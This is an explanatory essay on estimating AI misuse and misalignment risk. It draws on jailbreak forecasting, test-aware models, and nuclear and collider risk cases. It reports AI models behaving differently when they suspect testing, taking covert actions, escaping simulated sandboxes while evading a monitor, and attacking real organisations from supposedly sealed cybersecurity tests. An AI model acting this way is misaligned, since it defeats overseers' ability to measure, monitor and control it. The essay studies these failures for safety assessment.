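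The factor need not be a half. Jones and colleagues estimate it by converting each elicitation probability *p* into a score, *−ln(−ln p)*. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extremes such as record floods, gives reason to expect the highest scores to rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger numbers of prompts.

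Researchers tested the method on prompts that asked Claude models for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used a sample of 900 prompts to forecast how risky the worst of 90,000 would be, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Forecasting too low is more dangerous than forecasting too high because it makes a system look safer than it is.

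The researchers also tested a more realistic case, in which any useful answer counted and they had to estimate the probabilities by repeated sampling. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would work more than half the time. They also applied the method to a model's own conduct, using multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown and up to 100,000 different sets of instructions. The forecasts for single questions were off by about 5 percentage points on average, though a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what it does when carrying out tasks.

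A factor of ten is a wide margin, but the rule of three gives no estimate for failures too rare to show up in the sample. A bigger problem is that the forecasting method assumes real prompts come from the same source as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues left attackers who adapt to the model for later research. They think their forecasts would extend to a real service, which handles billions of prompts a day, but checking this would have cost too much. Their largest simulated deployments were only about a thousand times the size of the test.

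### Models that recognise tests

Later work suggests that results in tests and real use can differ a lot even when nobody is attacking. Two OpenAI researchers, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, compared how often six models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar situations from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. In 57% to 84% of the test cases, the models' output included a statement that they were being tested, compared with 5% to 24% of the real cases.

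Hsu and Arnesen explain that the models' behavior depended largely on what they inferred the test was for, whereas people usually worry that a model will behave better when it recognizes a test. When a model correctly inferred that it should respect warnings, it respected them 61% of the time. When it inferred that the test was about ignoring malicious instructions, that fell to 23%, perhaps because it treated the warning as a trick.

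*Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), an earlier study by OpenAI and the research group Apollo Research, describes training that reduced "covert actions", such as withholding relevant information, from 13% of cases to 0.4% for the model o3. But covert actions became more common when the researchers removed signs of test awareness from the models' written reasoning, and rarer when they added such signs, according to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*. Some of the 30-fold reduction may therefore occur only in tests. People usually expect this kind of error, in which tests make a safeguard look more reliable than it is.

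Since the error can go in either direction, a developer can't correct for it by adding a safety margin to the test result. The tests can still help a developer choose between two models by ranking them. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says that models which did better in the test on warnings also tended to do better in real use. But the ranking doesn't show how often the better model will misbehave.

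AISI's findings from December 2026 suggest that the problem is getting worse. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026) reports that in one test before release, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. Suppose a developer had 3,000 clean runs of such a test and had to discard the 96% in which the model considered whether it was being evaluated. With only 120 runs left, the upper bound on the failure rate would rise from 0.1% to 2.5%. This is pessimistic, because a model that considers whether it is being evaluated may conclude that it isn't, or behave the same way regardless.

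Better evidence on how recognition changes behaviour would narrow that range, but developers don't always publish it. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that Anthropic found test awareness shaping Mythos 5.2's choices in 43% of its audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. The company gave little indication of whether test awareness made those choices better or worse. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether the audit overstates or understates the danger.

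More realistic tests help for a while. OpenAI builds some from anonymised real conversations, but a model may still detect a test from small inconsistencies in the simulated tool responses, and later models may recognise tests that earlier ones didn't. A developer can also use AI agents to search for failures. Infobae reports that OpenAI's auditing agents caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked them and fabricating records. Such a search can show that a failure is possible but not how often it will happen, because the agents look for situations that may be very rare in practice.

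### What only monitoring can show

Before release, a developer can put an upper bound on how often its safeguards miss a fixed set of known attacks, down to about 3 divided by the number of trials. It can also measure how long a skilled team takes to get past all the safeguards together. With a method like the one Jones and colleagues used, it can extend these results to somewhat larger numbers of similar prompts. But it can't bound how often people will succeed with attacks that nobody has invented yet, or how often a model will misbehave in work unlike anything in the tests.

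OpenAI ran into the second problem in 2026 with a model trained for very long tasks. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) says limited use by the company's own staff revealed new types of failure that the tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from what it had learned. It now monitors its models in most of the settings where people use them.

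Monitoring counts only the failures that somebody notices. AISI checked one of its monitors, which looks for AI models that cheat in tests, against examples of cheating that people had identified by hand. AISI still treats the results as lower bounds, because the monitor may miss some cases. If a monitor catches 60% of known examples and flags 12 real incidents, the best estimate is about 20 incidents. But that assumes the real incidents are no harder to spot than the examples, and they would be harder to spot if a model hid what it was doing.

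Monitors may also miss more with each new model. AISI told models to break out of simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, 凤凰网 reports. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. The figures come from *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, in which Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than they expected. A developer therefore has to remeasure its monitor's detection rate for each model, because a fall in reported incidents could otherwise mean that the monitor is missing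 more of them.

Even with a perfect monitor, a clean record at one stage of a release justifies only a modest expansion at the next. By Littlewood and Strigini's rule of thumb, a system that has gone a million uses without a serious failure has about an even chance of getting through the next million without one. For a 95% chance of another clean stage, the developer could add only about 53,000 uses. Few companies would expand that slowly. They can accept worse odds when a failure is easy to repair. For irreversible failures, they would need protection that doesn't depend on the safeguard's record, such as keeping the model away from systems where it could do that much damage.

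## Can the estimate itself be trusted?

The invented system's figure of 0.03 harmful events a year is right only if the assessor has listed every route to the harm, the safeguards run wherever the estimate assumes they do, and nobody has slipped in the arithmetic. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that every calculated risk is conditional in this way. It is the chance of a disaster if the argument behind it is sound. Anyone who wants the actual chance has to add what could happen if the argument is flawed:

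*total risk = (chance the argument is sound × risk if it is sound) + (chance it is flawed × risk if it is flawed)*

Suppose an analyst calculates a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. If there is a 1% chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a 1% chance of catastrophe if it does, the total is 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.01, or about one in 10,000. That is a hundred times the calculated risk, and 99% of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. If the analyst spent another year reducing the calculated risk to one in a billion, the total would fall by only 1%. Doubling the original figure as a safety margin wouldn't help much, since two in a million is still far below one in 10,000.

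Doubt raises the total here, as it raised Anthropic's rating to "low", because a risk near zero can rise much further than it can fall. If the analyst had calculated 10%, the same doubts would change it to about 9.9%, too small a change to matter.

### How often careful arguments are wrong

Ord and colleagues use retractions as a rough guide to how often scientific papers are flawed. Journals had retracted about 1 in 16,000 papers in a large biomedical database, but one statistical study estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many serious errors never lead to a retraction, so the true rate of flaws is probably higher. Even hospital staff, who have strong reasons to be careful, get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong.

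Some flaws are simple mistakes. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric. Other flaws are in the model. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons but got 15, because they had left out the contribution of one form of lithium. Occasionally the background theory is flawed. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old before anyone knew that radioactivity heats it.

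A safety study for a particle collider at Brookhaven, in New York, put the chance that it would destroy the Earth below 2 in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps. Ord and colleagues note that even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step gives a 0.3% chance that something is wrong, which is over a million times the estimate. The argument did contain a mistake. The physicists had relied on the fact that natural collisions had never destroyed the Earth, but if one had, nobody would be alive to observe it. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out. Their corrected limit was even lower, so the mistake was harmless.

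*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist who worked on the safety of the Large Hadron Collider once spoke of a probability of disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰. If there were a one-in-a-million chance of a flaw in the reasoning, and a one-in-a-million chance of disaster given a flaw, the total would be one in a trillion, which is still tiny but 10²⁸ times larger than 10⁻⁴⁰.

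The collider's safety analysis had three arguments, each a backup to the one before. The first was that any tiny black holes would evaporate. The second was that any that didn't evaporate would be unable to shed their electric charge, in which case evidence from cosmic rays would already show that they were harmless. The third was that black holes able to consume the Earth quickly should also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument independently had a 1% chance of being wrong, all three would be wrong one time in a million. As with safeguards, multiplying the chances this way would be invalid if the arguments shared a mistake.

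### The Reactor Safety Study

Nuclear engineers argued publicly in the 1970s about whether such estimates could be trusted. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 (WASH-1400), led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Saul Levine of the US Atomic Energy Commission, estimated how often a reactor would melt down and how much harm would follow. No large American power reactor had ever had such an accident, so the study built its estimates from the failure rates of parts, using fault trees and event trees. It put the chance of a meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year.

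According to a history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), some officials wanted the study to prove that reactors were safe. The team's executive summary compared the danger to the public with that of meteorites, a comparison the anti-nuclear group WISE International calls absurd. Critics attacked the calculations so fiercely that in 1977 the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. The group praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible" and objected to the summary's "soothing tones", according to the NRC history.

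In an interview for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis said his group had no reason to think the study team had overstated or understated the risk, but was sure they had greatly understated the uncertainty. That uncertainty matters even if the best estimate is right. With 100 reactors, a rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year means one meltdown every 200 years. If the true rate were five times higher, there would be one every 40 years, and if it were 50 times higher, one every four years.

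Others thought they knew the direction of the error. WISE objects that the team assumed that reactors had no construction flaws and that parts didn't wear out. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019) similarly complains that reactor risk assessments in general assume workers make far fewer mistakes than they do. An industry reply, *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, argued that the study's results were at worst too optimistic by a factor of less than four, and were probably quite pessimistic.

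In January 1979 the NRC accepted the review group's findings and told its staff to use the method cautiously. About two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident began with a minor fault. A valve stuck open, and operators misread the situation and shut off much of the emergency cooling. Regulators had concentrated on sudden breaks in very large pipes, but the study had found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* credits the study with identifying key weaknesses that led to the accident.

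The study's estimate of one meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years looks less impressive. American power reactors had run for fewer than 1,000 reactor-years when the Three Mile Island accident happened in 1979, and at the estimated rate the chance of a meltdown that soon was less than 5%. One accident isn't enough to show that the estimate was wrong, but others followed. Counting Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986 and three reactors at Fukushima in 2011, there were five meltdowns in roughly the first 15,000 reactor-years worldwide, or about 1 in 3,000. That count is a little unfair to Rasmussen's team, who never studied Soviet reactors. But Fukushima's reactors were of American design, and a single tsunami disabled the safety systems of all three.

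People kept using the method because it had helped them find the right weaknesses, even though they couldn't rely on its estimate of total risk. The NRC now uses it widely, alongside engineering judgement. AI risk models may be useful in the same way, but only for scenarios that someone has included in the tree.

### Eleven months without a filter

In May 2025 Anthropic published a report arguing that its safeguards against biological misuse were sufficient. The safeguards included filters that block dangerous requests and answers, monitoring after the fact, and access controls. From that month until April 2026, the filters did not run on any of the platforms where outside contractors test and rate the company's models. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access to these platforms and produced some 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations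 with the models.

The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It turned off both blocking and logging, so reviewers received no information about dangerous requests. Access controls were also weak. Outside vendors did the vetting, and many had no screening that would have stopped even a low-level malicious actor, according to Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026).

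Once Anthropic discovered the gap, it had to go back to the raw transcripts. It had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people had sent through the platforms during those months, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from the company's own teams and 378 from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 of the red-teaming transcripts chosen at random. They found a handful of conversations that might have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks the gap is very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

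This is fairly reassuring, but the search was weakest where a clever attacker would have hidden. Anthropic admits that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, for instance as a red-teamer. Such a person's requests would have looked like part of the job. Even if all 30 sampled red-teaming transcripts were innocent, up to about 34 of the 378 might not have been, at the usual 95% confidence level.

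The gap was still open when Anthropic published its risk assessment in February 2026, and the company hadn't considered the contractor platforms as a possible source of risk. In August it raised its rating of the February risk from "very low" to "low" and wrote that the discovery made "other, similar issues unknown to us" more likely. Few companies publish such corrections, and this one is more informative than the original rating.

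A second failure involved the same kind of contractor. In April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic that a few contractors had used a flaw to get an access key for models outside their assigned work. The route had been open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the biological filters. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but had not found it before the tip.

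### Internet access that nobody noticed

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Two days later Anthropic began checking its own cybersecurity evaluations for anything similar, and by the next day it had found three of the four cases in which Claude models attacked real organisations from what should have been a sealed test. The earliest of the three dated from April. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), neither the company nor Irregular, the firm that built the tests, knew that the machines could reach the internet. The two victims Anthropic had managed to contact hadn't noticed anything either.

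In one case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library. It was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. The library's security system removed the package, while the people running the evaluation knew nothing about it.

The records were available, but Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts after the fact. Its efforts earlier in the year to improve monitoring had missed tests run by outside firms. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had been relying largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

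US Representative Casar's office (2026) asked whether Anthropic could confirm that these three incidents were the only ones. They weren't, and the company found a fourth in August.

Anthropic's first explanation also needed correcting. In July it described the cases as mainly operational failures, because the models had written that they thought they were in a simulation. Anthropic (2026) later concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief. When researchers edited the Mythos 5 record to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model usually carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An estimate revised in July would therefore have included the wrong cause.

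### Missing routes, idle safeguards and empty logs

Anthropic's February assessment had no entry for misuse by contractors, so its total would have been too low even if every other entry had been accurate. Leaving out a route to harm always lowers an estimate, and this is one reason to expect published totals to be too low. Such omissions can be hard to see even with hindsight. Before the summer of 2026, Anthropic had never run a cybersecurity test that combined conflicting evidence about whether the targets were real with a task the model couldn't solve within the rules. It didn't realise that such a test was missing until several models had already faced those conditions.

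A false assumption about coverage is easier to check. Red teams had tested Anthropic's filters at length, and their results may well have been right, but only for the traffic that the filters covered. Similarly, the evaluation prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but nobody had confirmed it. A company can find many such gaps by sending a harmless test request through every route, including the one contractors use, and seeing whether the filter blocks it. This takes much less work than building a better filter.

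The third mistake is to treat a lack of bad news as evidence of safety. Anthropic's records of blocked requests on the platforms would have been empty with logging off, whether or not anyone was trying to build a weapon. The Brookhaven physicists made the same mistake when they took comfort from the Earth's survival.

Even an accurate record of harm can be weak evidence. In the invented example, a year without a harmful event is likely whether or not the 5% bypass exists. An assessor who initially puts the probability of the bypass at 50% should lower it only to 44% after eleven months without a harmful event.

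thezvi applies this to Anthropic's claim that it would notice serious misbehaviour by its models. The company hadn't noticed the open internet connection until another developer's accident made it look, so he asks whether it really would.

### Outside review

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on a draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of its February assessment. That access was enough to find weak reasoning, but it wouldn't have revealed that a filter was disabled if the people answering the questions believed it was running.

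But preparing for a review can itself uncover incidents. Anthropic found the fourth incident because, while collecting transcripts to give to METR, it noticed a set that its first search had missed. Reviewers who ask for raw records may therefore learn more than those who ask for explanations, even if they never read most of the records. METR's agreement to investigate the four incidents gives it access to transcripts from outside the period when the incidents happened, and allows Anthropic's staff to share confidential information.

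Anthropic also had Claude Mythos 5 review the misalignment section of the August assessment, with access to internal messages, documents and code. The review took 24 minutes, and no human could have read as much in that time. The model judged the section largely faithful but found one part more reassuring than the full record supported. It also objected that the company had removed an informative incident entirely. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them. But Mythos 5 was one of the models under assessment, so its review is a poor check on any mistake that would also affect Claude's own judgement.

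### Incident data and scoring

Ord and colleagues suggest testing a model of rare disasters against smaller, more common ones. If a model predicts ten minor accidents for every major one, people can count the minor ones without waiting for a catastrophe.

AI companies have started to publish some of the necessary data. In a September threat report, Anthropic (2026) described misuse it had detected between December 2025 and August 2026. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, the company had found about 35 research efforts with potentially concerning biological activity in 30 days but couldn't tell whether the people involved meant any harm. The users in the cases it described in detail were working scientists.

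At that rate there would be more than 400 such efforts a year. If a quarter were malicious, there would be about 100 attempts, as in the invented example, but if one in a hundred were, there would be only about four. The data therefore leave the number of attempts uncertain by a factor of 25 or more. Incident counts also cover only the places where monitoring works, so they would have included nothing from the contractor platforms.

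Past estimates are harder to score when they are phrases such as "very low", but a company can score the assumptions behind them. Suppose it makes 40 statements like "this filter runs on all traffic", each with 95% confidence. About two should be false. If an audit finds that eight are false, the company is wrong about such statements 20% of the time. A safety argument that needs five of them to be true then has a 67% chance of containing a false one, compared with 23% if the stated confidence had been right. This gives a direct but rough estimate of the chance that an argument is flawed, and the company can get it before any disaster happens.

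### Allowing for gaps that nobody has found

Even the best checks will leave some gaps, and the assessor can add an explicit allowance for them. The table applies Ord and colleagues' formula to the invented example, where the calculated risk is 0.03 events a year and the regulator's limit is 0.1.

| Chance that the estimate is flawed | Total if the flaw lets 5% of attempts bypass the safeguards | Total if the flaw means no safeguard works |
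|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.032 | 0.08 |
| 5% | 0.042 | 0.28 |
| 10% | 0.055 | 0.53 |
| 30% | 0.105 | 1.5 |

These percentages are guesses, but it is still better to include them in a careful calculation. An assessor who leaves the allowance out has in effect set it to zero, the one value that nobody could defend after the events of 2026. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares AI risk with the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, similarly argues that risk management in general often means making choices with imprecise and contested probabilities.

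The guess doesn't have to be precise either. If the worst plausible flaw is a 5% bypass, the system stays within the limit unless the chance of a flaw is above about 28%. If a single flaw could disable every safeguard, that chance has to be below 1.4% to stay within the limit. The developer then has a specific claim to defend and a good reason to ensure that no single setting can turn off every safeguard.

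A company's own history can narrow the guess further. Suppose it discovers four gaps a year in its safeguards, and the gaps have lasted six months on average. It then has about two undiscovered gaps at any moment. If one gap in 20 is serious, there is roughly a 10% chance that a serious one is open now. Such numbers seem plausible given Anthropic's record. Besides the cases above, thezvi describes filters that should have kept certain research transcripts out of the training data but were misconfigured for several generations of models.

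Comparing two searches of the same records can also suggest how much both missed. Ecologists use this method to estimate the number of fish in a lake, by marking one catch and counting how many marked fish turn up in the next. Anthropic already knew of four incidents when it ran a much wider search, which found those four again and nothing else as serious. If the wider search was equally likely to catch any incident, finding all four suggests that few remain undiscovered. This is weak evidence because it rests on only four incidents, and it doesn't apply to anything that all of Anthropic's searches were bad at recognising.

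Ord and colleagues reject the worry that an allowance for unknown flaws would forbid everything. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world, but they argue that there is no known way it could, and that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to be disastrous, so the two possibilities cancel out. By contrast, AI systems that can help with weapons or break into computer networks have plausible ways of doing harm. Ord and colleagues also accept that their own argument may be flawed. But even with a 90% chance that a published one-in-a-billion estimate should be taken at face value, a 10% chance that the right figure was one in a million would raise the average to about one in 10 million, a hundred times the published estimate.

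A fixed allowance may give a developer little reason to improve its filter. With a 5% chance that no safeguard works, the total is 0.28 events a year, and halving the filter's failure probability lowers that total by only about 5%. The allowance should therefore shrink when the developer does something that makes a hidden gap less likely or less harmful, such as passing surprise checks on every route or separating the logging from the filter's off switch. It should grow when somebody finds a gap that had been open for eleven months.
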